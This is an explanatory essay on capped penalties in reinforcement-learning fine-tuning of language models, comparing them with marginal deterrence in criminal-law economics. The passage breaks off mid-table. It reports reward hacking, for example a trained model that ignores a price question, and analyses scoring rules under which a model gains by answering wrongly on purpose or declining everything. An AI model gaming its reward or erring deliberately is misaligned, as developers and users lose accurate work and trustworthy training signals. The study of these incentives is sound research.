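# Capped penalties in reinforcement learning and the incentive to limit further errors

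## Rewards, penalties and caps

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers use it on language models that have already learned to write by predicting text. The score for an answer usually falls when the answer contains errors, such as a false claim, a broken feature or a forbidden action. Many scoring rules use a capped penalty, which stops growing once the errors reach a set number or severity. Past that point, further errors don't lower the score, so training may give the model no reason to avoid them. Economists who study crime know the same problem from sentencing, where an offender who already faces the maximum sentence faces no extra punishment for offending again.

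### How RL fine-tuning works

RL fine-tuning starts from a model that can already follow instructions. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability. In each training step, the policy samples some outputs, a *grader* scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make better outputs more likely and worse ones less likely. The grader can be a program that checks answers, a second language model with a list of requirements, or a *reward model*, a network trained on human judgements of which of two answers is better. The grader's score is the *reward*. In the standard set-up for language models, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an episode is one prompt and one complete answer, with a single reward for the whole episode. For an agent that runs commands and reads the results, an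 episode can be a long chain of actions.

A reward means little alone. A score of 0.6 is good if the other answers to the same prompt got 0.2, and poor if they got 0.9. The algorithm therefore works with the *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse an output did than some comparison set. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, the comparison set is a group of answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of answer i is

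A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. Because each answer is compared with the others in its group, a group with identical rewards has only zero advantages, and the policy learns nothing from the comparison. An answer full of errors can have a positive advantage if the rest of the group did worse. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, instead compares each output with a second network's prediction.

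No grader measures quality perfectly. If training pushes hard enough on the score, the policy may drift into outputs that score well and are bad, such as repeated phrases or fluent mathematics with wildly wrong answers. The usual remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the model as it stood before RL fine-tuning, the *reference model*, and to subtract something from the reward for straying from it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same reason for this term, that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's mistakes. The quantity to maximise becomes

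average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average, over outputs the policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. It is zero when the two models agree and large when the policy favours outputs that the reference model would hardly ever produce. The number β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given amount of drift. Lambert notes that many developers who train models to reason on checkable problems have removed the KL term entirely. Whether the term is kept matters beyond a cap, because its pull towards the reference model does not depend on how the grader counts errors.

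### Penalties and marginal penalties

The penalty P(n) is the amount that n errors in an output take off the reward. The *marginal penalty* of the nth error is P(n) − P(n − 1), the amount that error adds to the penalty from the earlier ones. As an example, we can compare a penalty of 0.3 per error with no limit to the same penalty capped at 1.

| Errors | Penalty, no cap | Marginal penalty, no cap | Penalty, cap at 1 | Marginal penalty, cap at 1 |
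|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 |

The two schemes give the same penalty for up to three errors. Under the cap, the fourth error adds the remaining 0.1, and the fifth and sixth add nothing. An output with six errors still receives the maximum penalty, so it scores far below one with no errors, but it scores the same as one with four or five.

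The cap also affects the advantages. For a group of four answers with 0, 2, 4 and 6 errors and a starting reward of 1, the GRPO formula without a cap gives advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training discourages the six-error answer three times as strongly as the four-error one. With the cap, the advantages are about 1.59, 0.12, −0.86 and −0.86, so training discourages the four-error and six-error answers equally.

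Some penalties are uncapped. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) is a set of industrial planning tasks for testing RL algorithms. In its inventory problem, every quantity outside its permitted range adds to the total penalty in proportion to how far outside it is.

### Four forms of saturation

A hard cap is one kind of *saturating penalty*, a penalty whose growth either stops at a limit or gradually falls towards zero. The formulas for the four forms relevant here use s_j for the severity of the jth error, p_j for its penalty, and c, C and k for constants that the designer picks.

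**A cap on the severity of one error.** The penalty for each error rises with its severity up to a limit, and the penalties for separate errors add up:

p_j = min(k × s_j, c), and P = p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n

A flat penalty per error is the extreme case of a capped penalty. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) scores each sentence of a model's reasoning 1 if the evidence supports it, 0 if the evidence is neutral and −1 if the evidence contradicts it. A date one year off and an invented court case would both score −1.

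**A cap on the sum over an output or episode.** The penalties add up without regard to number until the total meets a ceiling:

P = min(p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n, C)

*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the scheme in the table to train a model that writes web applications. The penalty is 0.35 for each core feature that is missing altogether and smaller for lesser faults, with the total capped just below 1. Three missing core features add up to 1.05, which is over the cap, so an application that lacks three gets the same reward as one that lacks six. Timing also matters in a long episode, because an agent that reaches the cap on its tenth action may have two hundred actions left in which further errors add no penalty.

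**One-strike grading.** A single detected error brings the full penalty:

P = 0 if n = 0, and P = C if n ≥ 1

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) reward a model in this way for factual accuracy. A verifier compares the whole response with documents from the web, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. The first error therefore incurs the full penalty, and further errors add nothing to it.

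**A smooth squashing function.** Here the designer passes the whole raw score through a curve that flattens out. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, take the raw score r of an answer, subtract the score r_ref of an answer from the reference model, and apply the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1:

R = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

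Every error lowers the reward under this rule, but later errors lower it by very little. If an answer starts with the same raw score as the reference answer and each error lowers that score by 1, the first error reduces the reward by 0.231, the second by 0.150, the third by 0.072 and the sixth by 0.004, about a fifty-fifth of the first reduction.

Fu and colleagues flattened the upper end of the curve to keep training from pushing the policy toward extreme scores. Because the sigmoid is symmetrical, it flattens at the bottom as well. A limit at the upper end can also leave errors unpenalized. One of the simpler rules they tested replaces every score above 5 with 5, so an answer with a raw score of 8 could contain additional errors worth 3 points and still receive the same reward. A ceiling on the reward therefore removes the penalty for the first few errors in an otherwise excellent answer,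 whereas a cap on the penalty removes it for further errors in an answer that is already bad.

### Number and severity

An output can get worse by containing more errors or a more serious one. With a cap on the penalty for each error's severity, the total penalty still grows with the number of errors, so ten small falsehoods receive ten times the penalty of one. But once an error reaches the cap, making it more serious adds no penalty. With a cap on the total penalty, both number and severity count until the total reaches the cap. After that, the policy can add an error or worsen an existing one without further penalty. One-strike grading puts every output with a detected error in that position.

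Which kind of cap a designer has built depends partly on what the grader counts as one error. Suppose an agent deletes a thousand files with one command. A grader that records one violation and deducts a fixed amount has capped severity, even if nobody intended it, but one that records a thousand violations and stops adding penalties at the fourth has capped the number. Jin and colleagues' grader for web applications keeps only the most severe finding for each requirement, so two separate bugs that break the same requirement count once, while a single bug that breaks two requirements counts twice. Keeping one finding per requirement caps the number of errors counted for that requirement, within the larger cap on the sum.

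### Clipping and normalisation are something else

The training run of Jin and colleagues also uses ratio clipping, gradient clipping and normalisation within groups. A capped penalty can make an output with six errors score the same as one with four. None of these methods does that, but people could easily mistake them for a capped penalty because they all limit the size of something.

PPO and GRPO use ratio clipping. These algorithms may take several small steps on one batch of outputs, and for each token (a word or piece of a word) they track the ratio of its probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that produced the batch. Once the ratio has moved past a set band in the direction the advantage favours, the objective becomes flat and the token gets no further push. If a token in a bad answer had a probability of 0.10 and the band extends 20% either way,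 the algorithm stops pushing the probability down for the rest of the batch once it drops below 0.08. The policy then samples a fresh batch, the ratio starts again from 1, and training can lower the probability further. Clipping limits how far the policy moves in one round but doesn't affect how the grader ranks two outputs.

Gradient clipping acts later still, on the list of adjustments that the algorithm is about to make to the model's parameters (the gradient). It shrinks the whole list if its size exceeds a threshold, typically 1.0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that RL needs clipping because one bad batch can produce a gradient a hundred times the normal size and wreck the model in a single step. Every adjustment shrinks by the same factor, so an output that warranted a stronger push than another in the same batch still gets one.

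Normalisation within a group, which is the division by the standard deviation in the GRPO formula, resembles a cap most closely and is the most likely to mislead. Suppose seven of eight answers in a group have the same reward and the other has a violation that adds a penalty of L. The violating answer's advantage is −√7, about −2.65, whatever L is, so raising the penalty from 1 to 100 does not change the update. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, encountered this problem with agents that could either act at once or first check for a rare hidden hazard. They multiplied the negative rewards by 4 and then by 8, and most of the episodes with a hazard still ended in a violation.

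Normalisation rescales a group's rewards but keeps their order, even when the penalty looks as if it has stopped growing. In the uncapped group of four above, four errors still gave −0.45 and six gave −1.34. A cap gives the two answers the same reward before normalisation, so rescaling cannot separate them. A designer can restore a penalty that normalisation is muting by computing the advantage differently (some versions of GRPO leave out the division), but this cannot restore a difference that a cap has removed from the reward.

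### How often a policy gets past the cap

A zero marginal penalty affects training only through outputs that reach the cap, and the form of the cap strongly affects how many do. Suppose a biography makes forty factual claims, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong. Under one-strike grading, about 55% of such biographies contain an error and so reach the cap, where further errors add no penalty. Under the scheme in the table, which reaches the cap at four errors, the figure is about 0.8%, at least at the start of training, and a designer might reasonably ignore these cases. These figures can be misleading, however, because errors are often not independent. An agent that has misunderstood its task may make thirty errors in a row, and limiting further errors would be most useful in those episodes.

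It is unclear whether a policy that has passed the cap stops limiting its errors, or whether something else, such as the pull of the reference model, still restrains it. If it does stop, it is also unclear how much that matters, since the policy seldom passes the cap.

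## Where penalties are capped in AI training, and why

Developers have limited the size of rewards and penalties since the first deep reinforcement learning systems. Their reasons, some of them good, mostly have little to do with repeated errors.

### Game scores and reward-model scores

In 2013 researchers at DeepMind trained a neural network to play seven Atari video games from the screen image. The network, called a deep Q-network or DQN, predicts how much future reward each available action will bring, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest prediction. A good move earns one point in some games and hundreds in others. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replaced every reward with its sign during training:

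clipped reward = +1 if r > 0, 0 if r = 0, −1 if r < 0

The network learns by reducing the squared gap between its prediction and the actual outcome, so its parameters change in proportion to the gap. A 1,000-point event can change them about a thousand times as much as a one-point event, so a learning rate (which scales each adjustment) that suits one game would disrupt training on another. Clipping let the team use the same learning rate for every game. They acknowledged the drawback in the same paragraph of their paper, writing that the agent "cannot differentiate between rewards of different magnitude".

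*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) makes the same criticism, that the agent cannot distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000, even when they come from very different situations in the game. A move that loses 1,000 points also receives the same −1 as a move that loses one point. This caps the severity of one error, but each further error still adds to the total penalty.

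Clipping changed how agents played. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet earns 25 points and a ghost at least 100, but in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) found that an agent trained on clipped rewards did not favour ghosts over pellets. They replaced clipping with Pop-Art, which keeps a running estimate of the size of the numbers the network must predict and trains the network on rescaled versions of those numbers. When the scale changes, Pop-Art adjusts the last layer so that the network's predictions in game points stay the same. The resulting agent hunted ghosts and scored higher.

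Without the clip, the Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped agent in only 32 of 57 games. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the mothership quickly for a large bonus and move to the next level, but the clipped agent scored more points by shooting at anything that moved. Both agents gave little weight to rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away, which led the Pop-Art agent to overvalue the large bonus.

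Reward models raise a similar problem, because the number they assign to an answer has no natural limit. Fu and colleagues note that developers often clip or rescale this number before training on it. One of the rules in their own training code is

reward = clip(r, μ − s, μ + s)

where μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores. Any answer more than one standard deviation below the mean gets the lowest reward, and making it worse costs nothing further. If scores follow a bell curve, that is about one answer in six.

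### Costs in safety benchmarks

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* is a set of simulated environments in which a robot must complete tasks while avoiding hazards. It separates costs from rewards, an approach called constrained RL: the agent maximises the reward while keeping the cost in check. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that should arrive as fast as possible but also obey traffic rules. A setting named constrain_indicator turns the cost of each time step into a yes-or-no value:

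cost at step t = 1 if the agent violates any constraint at step t, 0 otherwise

Research on safe RL often uses a cost of 1 for each unsafe time step, regardless of how many violations occur in that step or how severe they are. A robot that hits two obstacles at once incurs the same cost as one that brushes a single obstacle. The total still grows with each step, so twenty steps inside a hazard cost 20. The robot therefore has an incentive to leave the hazard quickly, but while it is inside, the cost gives it no incentive to stay near the edge or avoid hitting something else.

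### A capped rubric for web applications

Jin and colleagues, who work at Ant Group's Inclusion AI, used the capped web-application reward mentioned earlier to train Ling-3.0-Flash, a language model with 124 billion parameters. A second language model reads the code, without running it, and looks for faults in stages. The reward is

- 0 if the answer contains no usable web page, or if the code has a serious syntax error
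- 0.1 if the code is valid but would fail when run
- 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − P) if the application would run

P is the rubric penalty, and ε is a small positive number:

P = min(sum of penalties for unmet requirements, 1 − ε)

The checks for valid and working code are one-strike grading. One serious syntax error brings the reward to 0, and so do twenty. For applications that pass these checks, the penalty for each requirement depends on its type and on how badly the application fails it:

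| Type of requirement | Missing altogether | Present but broken | Small flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Rule or calculation | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Visible output or presentation | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Suppose the model writes a budget planner, and the grader finds six faults:

| Fault | Penalty | Sum so far | Reward | Fall in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 1.000 | – |
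| No way to enter an expense (core, missing) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.720 | 0.280 |
| Editing an expense fails (core, broken) | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.520 | 0.200 |
| No check on overspending (rule, missing) | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.320 | 0.200 |
| Monthly totals are wrong (rule, broken) | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.224 | 0.096 |
| No way to save the budget (core, missing) | 0.35 | 1.32 | 0.200 | 0.024 |
| No list of past months (core, missing) | 0.35 | 1.67 | 0.200 | 0 |

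A missing core feature lowers the reward by 0.28 when it is the only fault, by 0.024 when it is the fifth fault in this list, and not at all when it is the sixth. According to the paper's appendix, once the sum reaches the limit, "further findings leave the scalar reward unchanged".

The cap is meant to keep the reward for every working application above the reward for every broken one. Without it, an application that lacked four core features would have a penalty of 1.4 and a reward of −0.12, which is lower than the 0 given to an application whose code does not load. The policy could then raise its reward by adding a syntax error to a poor application.

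Faults in this system affect training through weights on the code as well as through the reward. When an answer has a negative advantage, training pushes down three times as hard on the pieces of code that the grader blames for a fault, and 1.5 times as hard on related code. These weights also apply to faults beyond the cap, so the missing list of past months in the example could still affect training if the grader can trace it to some code. But the weights only multiply the advantage, so they have no effect when all eight answers to a prompt are at the cap, because every advantage is then zero. The reference model has no effect either, because Jin and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero.

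They also tried a cap that took effect at the first fault, with a reward of 1 for an application that met every requirement and 0 for any other. With this one-strike reward, the share of applications that passed a separate benchmark rose only from 26.85% before RL to 27.00% after it. The share reached 33.00% with the graded reward and 41.25% when they added the weights on faulty code. When all eight answers in a group have at least one fault, one-strike grading gives them all 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. The graded reward also distinguishes code that fails to run, so the later cap may not explain all of the difference.

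### Keeping updates stable

The oldest argument for capping is that one enormous reward or penalty can undo a lot of learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues show why deep networks are especially vulnerable. In the lower layers, the size of an update depends on the prediction error multiplied by the weights of the top layer, and both grow with the size of the rewards. Doubling the rewards therefore quadruples those updates. In their tests on 57 Atari games, typical update sizes spanned more than six orders of magnitude without clipping and almost four with it. Pop-Art, which rescales instead of clipping, brought the range below two and preserved the difference between large and small rewards.

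PPO has a related weakness, because the second network that predicts rewards (the *critic*) must learn to predict the extreme ones as well. Fu and colleagues prove a limit on how widely its targets can vary. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, and γ is the factor by which each step of delay shrinks a later reward, the total future reward can't exceed 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1 − γ). A quantity confined to a range of width w has a variance of at most w²/4. The range here has width 2/(1 − γ), so

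variance of total future reward ≤ 1 / (1 − γ)²

The bound is very loose, allowing a variance of a million at the value they used, γ = 0.999. A simpler and stronger argument for their case is that their sigmoid gives one reward between 0 and 1 at the end of the answer, so its variance can't exceed 1/4, whereas the variance of a raw reward-model score has no limit. In their experiments, the critic's errors were much steadier with the sigmoid.

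The argument needs some changes for GRPO, which has no critic and whose normalisation already keeps a huge penalty from producing a huge advantage. But such a penalty still shrinks the differences between the other answers' advantages. Suppose seven answers have rewards between 0 and 1 and the eighth has −100. The standard deviation is then about 33, so answers with rewards of 0 and 1 have advantages that differ by only 0.03. Without a cap, the policy learns to avoid whatever the eighth answer did but learns almost nothing about which of the other seven was best.

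### Limiting the damage from a faulty grader

Graders make mistakes, and a cap limits how much a mistake can add to the penalty. Suppose a fact-checking program misreads the format of an answer and reports forty errors where there are none. At 0.3 per error, the penalty is 12 without a cap and 1 with the cap from the earlier example. Double counting is a milder version of the same problem. Jin and colleagues merge repeated reports about one requirement, but they acknowledge that two requirements with overlapping content can still produce two deductions for one fault. The cap limits the total of such deductions, but it also limits the penalty for an answer that really does contain forty errors.

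Mistakes in the policy's favour cause a different problem, *reward hacking*, the drift towards bad but high-scoring outputs described earlier. In one case from Fu and colleagues, a user asked how the price of a Caribbean trip compared with that of a trip to Las Vegas. The trained model wrote at length about beaches and snorkelling but never discussed the prices.

They tested whether bounded rewards would reduce this. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), is the sigmoid described earlier, σ(r − r_ref). The name comes from a standard model of preferences, under which this quantity is the probability, according to the reward model, that a judge would prefer the policy's answer to the reference answer. They fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, on good answers, and then trained it further with PPO on about 33,000 prompts. The reward model picked the better answer in about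 70% of test pairs, so it had plenty of flaws to exploit. Another language model then compared the results with the model as it stood before PPO, so 50% means no change:

| Reward used in training | Limits | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | None | 0.1% |
| Score standardised with running mean and standard deviation | None | 0.03% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation either side of the running mean | Both ends | 0% |
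| Score rescaled between running minimum and maximum | Both ends | 67.0% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | Top only | 47.6% |
| PAR | Both ends | 70.8% |

Training on the raw score ruined the model, and PAR improved it. Training on the clipped score failed completely, even though that score had limits at both ends, possibly because the limits follow the running mean. When the policy's scores rise, the ceiling rises too, so training can keep pushing them higher. But the rule based on the running minimum and maximum also has moving limits, and it worked well. Evidently, a limit on the reward is not enough by itself, and the shape and position of the curve also matter.

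PAR did not help every model. With PPO on a second dataset, training on raw scores eventually collapsed for Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, and PAR prevented the collapse. Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse with either reward, and under GRPO its final win rate was slightly higher with the raw score (about 84%) than with PAR (about 81%). Fu and colleagues report that PAR does little to improve the best version of the model reached during training. Its main benefit is that the model stays good for longer, which gives the developer more time to stop training before the model deteriorates.

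All of this supports capping high scores much more than capping low ones. The reward model's preference agreed fairly well with the outside judge up to about 0.8 and became unreliable above that. Fu and colleagues argue that optimisation is relatively safe at low scores and that the policy should learn fast there. But their sigmoid flattens at the bottom as well as the top, which slows learning for very bad answers. The incentive to avoid getting worse is about one fourteenth as strong for an answer that scores 4 below the reference answer as for one that scores level with it.

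PAR flattens at both ends, while the logarithm of a sigmoid flattens only at the top. The two rules also subtract different reference scores, so the gap between 47.6% and 70.8% isn't enough to show that a lower limit helps. PAR's flat lower end may have made little difference in these experiments, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model and few answers are likely to score far below the reference at first.

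### Bounded penalties for misplaced confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give a mathematical argument for limits. They train a model to state, with each answer, a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward, in which c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, is

R = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that the model gets the best average result by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is p and the model states it honestly, the average reward is

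p − p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = p²

This rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. On questions that require combining several facts, the method reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy to 0.03, from 0.37 with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, and accuracy hardly changed (62.1% against 63.0%).

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it has no upper limit on the penalty. A wrong answer costs 4.6 at a confidence of 0.99 and 9.2 at 0.9999. With this score in place of the squared term, the average reward for an honest model is

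p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The model's expected reward is −0.19 when p, the probability that its best answer is correct, is 0.5, and it becomes positive only when p is above about 0.65. The model can always get exactly 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of zero, so below that threshold it does better by being wrong on purpose.

A larger bonus for correct answers doesn't fully solve this. Damani and colleagues prove that better answers always receive more reward only if the bonus is at least as large as the difference between the penalty for being right and the penalty for being wrong, at every confidence p. For the Brier score this difference is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic score it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite bonus is large enough.

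The effect also appeared in a small guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities, then had to predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with zero confidence. When trained with the logarithmic score, it learned to give the invalid answer nearly every time, and its accuracy was 0. With the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time. But on the realistic questions, the logarithmic score caused no such collapse, and accuracy was 59.5%, slightly below the 62.1% with the Brier score. The risk of collapse therefore depends on how often the model is very unsure.

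Capping the penalty does not guarantee good behaviour either. When Damani and colleagues kept the Brier score but removed the bonus for correct answers, accuracy again fell to zero, because an empty answer with zero confidence got a perfect score.

The Brier score also shows that a penalty can have a maximum and still keep increasing until it gets there. For a wrong answer, raising the confidence from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.01 to the penalty, and raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.19. The penalty stops at 1 only because confidence does. So the argument for bounded scoring rules is a reason to avoid unlimited penalties, but not a reason to let the penalty level off for the worst errors.

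### Large penalties can teach a model to do nothing

A model that can decline to answer may respond to heavy penalties by declining everything. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, studied this with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. A model with a chance p of being right gains on average by answering only if p − λ(1 − p) is above zero, which means

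p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the model should answer when its confidence is above 50%. The threshold rises to about 91% with λ = 10 and about 95% with λ = 20.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. With no penalty, the model answered everything and got about 15% wrong. With a penalty λ between 1 and 5, errors fell below 2%, and the model declined mostly hard puzzles. With λ = 10, the training nearly failed. After about 80 steps the model was declining 97% of even the easy puzzles, though by step 300 this had fallen to 10%. With λ = 20, it ended up declining everything and did not recover. One likely reason is that when every answer in a group is "I don't know", all the rewards are 0, so the policy gets no training signal to start answering again.

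The effect was milder on competition mathematics with a somewhat larger model. Raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the share of problems the model declined rose from almost zero to 34%. That trade might be worth making for medical advice but probably isn't for homework help. Telling a model about a penalty has much less effect than training it with one. When Mohamadi and colleagues warned eleven leading models in the prompt that a wrong answer carried a penalty of up to 100 points, the models still almost never declined to answer.

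Each answer in these experiments was either right or wrong, so λ was the penalty for a first and only error. The results are a reason to keep that penalty moderate, but they don't directly show that later errors should carry no penalty. Still, the same arithmetic is a strong reason to cap the total penalty in long tasks, where errors tend to cluster.

Suppose an agent earns 0.5 for finishing a task. It has a 10% chance of misunderstanding the task, in which case it fails and makes thirty errors, and otherwise it makes none. With an uncapped penalty of 0.3 per error, attempting the task is worth 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 9 = −0.45 on average, so the agent does better by doing nothing. With the total penalty capped at 1, attempting it is worth 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35. The designer could instead make the attempt worthwhile by reducing the uncapped penalty to less than 0.15 per error, but that would more than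 halve the penalty for each error in ordinary episodes, where most of the errors may be.

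## Marginal deterrence: why a worse act needs a worse penalty

Since the eighteenth century, writers on criminal law have studied the incentives of people who already face the maximum penalty. The English proverb "one might as well be hanged for a sheep as for a lamb" describes the problem. If the penalty for stealing either animal is hanging, a thief who has decided to risk it may as well take the bigger one. Such a penalty provides no *marginal deterrence*, the economists' term for discouraging a worse or further offence with an extra penalty.

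### Beccaria and Bentham on proportion

In *Of Crimes and Punishments*, an Italian book of the 1760s, Beccaria wanted crimes ranked from those that threaten a whole society down to the smallest injustice against one person, with a matching scale of punishments. If two crimes do unequal harm and carry equal punishment, he wrote, "there is nothing to deter men from committing the greater" whenever it offers a greater advantage. The advantage matters because equal punishment only removes a reason not to commit the greater crime, and the offender still needs some reason to commit it.

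Bentham (1789), in *Of the Proportion Between Punishments and Offences*, gave the lawmaker four aims. The law should prevent all offences where that is worthwhile. It should lead anyone who will offend anyway to choose a less harmful offence, and anyone who has settled on an offence to do no more harm than the purpose requires. It should do all this with as little punishment as possible.

Bentham's example of the third aim closely resembles a capped penalty. Suppose the law punishes ten blows no more severely than five. The last five blows then go unpunished, and Bentham expected anyone who struck five to strike five more, having "the pleasure of giving these five for nothing". He complained that almost every page of every legal code he had seen broke this rule. But he also noted that an offender's profit does not always grow with the harm, since a thief in a hurry may carry off things he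 can't use.

In *The Rationale of Punishment*, Bentham applied the same reasoning to burglars. Killing the householder makes a theft easier and leaves fewer witnesses, so a law that punishes theft as severely as theft with murder gives burglars a motive to kill. He added that great punishments for small offences leave lawmakers unable to punish larger ones more severely.

Bentham's second objection to a fixed maximum penalty was that a crime's profit may exceed it. Some Anglo-Saxon laws set a price of 200 shillings for killing a peasant and 7,200 for killing the king. An heir could therefore kill the king, pay the 7,200 shillings, and gain the throne. Here the limit fails to deter the crime at all, whereas in the example of the ten blows it fails only to deter the later ones.

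Some critics thought such fine adjustments to penalties were pointless because passionate people don't calculate. Bentham replied that everyone calculates, some more exactly than others, and that people driven by greed calculate most. He conceded that a penal code can't guide anyone if it is too intricate to remember. RL fine-tuning avoids this difficulty because the algorithm updates the policy directly from the reward, whether or not the model has information about the grading rules.

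### Becker's high penalties and Stigler's thief

Economists paid little attention to the subject for most of the next two centuries. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an article that first appeared in 1968, revived it with a model in which a person offends if the expected benefit is greater than that of spending the time on something else. Society then chooses its policy to minimise a total loss:

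L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × f × O

O is the number of offences, p the probability of conviction and f the size of the punishment. D is the damage from the offences, and C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The last term is the cost of the punishments. The constant b is about 0 for fines, which only move money from one person to another, and more than 1 for prison, which takes away the offender's freedom and costs the state money.

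Suppose offenders are risk neutral, meaning they care only about the average penalty, p × f. A 1 in 100 chance of a $10,000 fine then deters them as well as a 1 in 10 chance of a $1,000 fine, and takes far fewer police officers to enforce. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100,000 fine takes fewer still. Becker concluded that for such offenders, the loss is smallest when p is close to zero and f is very high. If offenders dislike risk, the case for rare and severe punishment is even stronger.

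Becker did not recommend maximal penalties in every case, although he is often associated with them because of this argument. If offenders like risk, the best policy uses moderate values of both p and f. He thought most offenders probably do like risk, because judges and statistical studies both suggested that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. More importantly here, he worked out the best policy for one kind of offence at a time. He acknowledges in a footnote that penalties for competing offences also affect what people do, but he does not include those penalties in deriving the result.

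Stigler (1974) made graduated penalties central to *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, a reply first published in 1970. He summarized the point as "marginal costs are necessary to marginal deterrence". If the law cuts off a thief's hand for taking five dollars, he wrote, the thief might as well take $5,000. If it executes people for a minor assault, it has no harsher penalty left to deter murder.

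He showed the problem in Becker's own formula for the expected utility of a crime that brings in Y dollars:

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

U is the value the offender places on money. If p and f stay the same however much the offender takes, then each extra dollar changes expected utility by

p × U′(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U′(Y)

U′ is the value of one more dollar. It is positive at any level of wealth, so the whole expression is positive and a larger theft is always better for the thief. This is true however severe f is, so a harsher fixed penalty may deter more people from stealing, but it can't deter a thief from taking more. Stigler concluded that the expected penalty must rise with the expected gain, fast enough that a larger offence brings no net benefit.

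### Two decisions in one model

Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, put both decisions into one small model in order to study California's "three strikes" law. A person can commit no crime, a lesser crime with gain L and penalty P_L, or a greater crime with gain H and penalty P_H. With probability p the attempt fails and brings the penalty instead of the gain. People also differ in a personal cost θ, which covers conscience and anything else that makes crime unattractive to them, and which grows with the seriousness of the crime. In the simplest version, where a penalty twice as large hurts twice as much, the value of the lesser crime is

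(1 − p) × L − p × P_L − θ × L

and the value of the greater crime has H and P_H in place of L and P_L. Setting the value of the lesser crime to at least zero and rearranging gives the condition for offending at all:

θ ≤ (1 − p) − p × P_L / L

This boundary between offending and not offending is the *participation margin*. Setting the value of the greater crime above that of the lesser one gives the condition for choosing the greater:

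θ ≤ (1 − p) − p × (P_H − P_L) / (H − L)

The *severity margin* is the choice between a lesser and a greater offence by someone who will offend anyway. Participation depends on the penalty for the lesser offence, P_L, while severity depends on the gap between the two penalties. Raising P_L alone therefore makes the lesser offence less attractive than before compared with not offending, but makes the greater offence more attractive compared with the lesser one.

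Suppose an attempt fails one time in five, the gains from the lesser and greater crimes are 10 and 20, and the penalties are 10 and 40. A hundred people have values of θ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The participation condition is θ ≤ 0.8 − 0.2 × 10/10 = 0.6, so 60 people offend. The severity condition is θ ≤ 0.8 − 0.2 × 30/10 = 0.2, so 20 of the 60 choose the greater crime.

### Raising the bottom of the scale or lowering the top

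A lawmaker can flatten this scale by raising the penalty for the lesser crime, as harsh sentencing laws do, or by lowering the penalty for the greater one, as a cap does. The middle rows below show a small change of each kind, and each narrows the gap from 30 to 25. The last two rows have no gap.

| Scale | P_L | P_H | No crime | Lesser crime | Greater crime | Greater crime as share of offences |
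|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| Bottom raised slightly | 15 | 40 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 60% |
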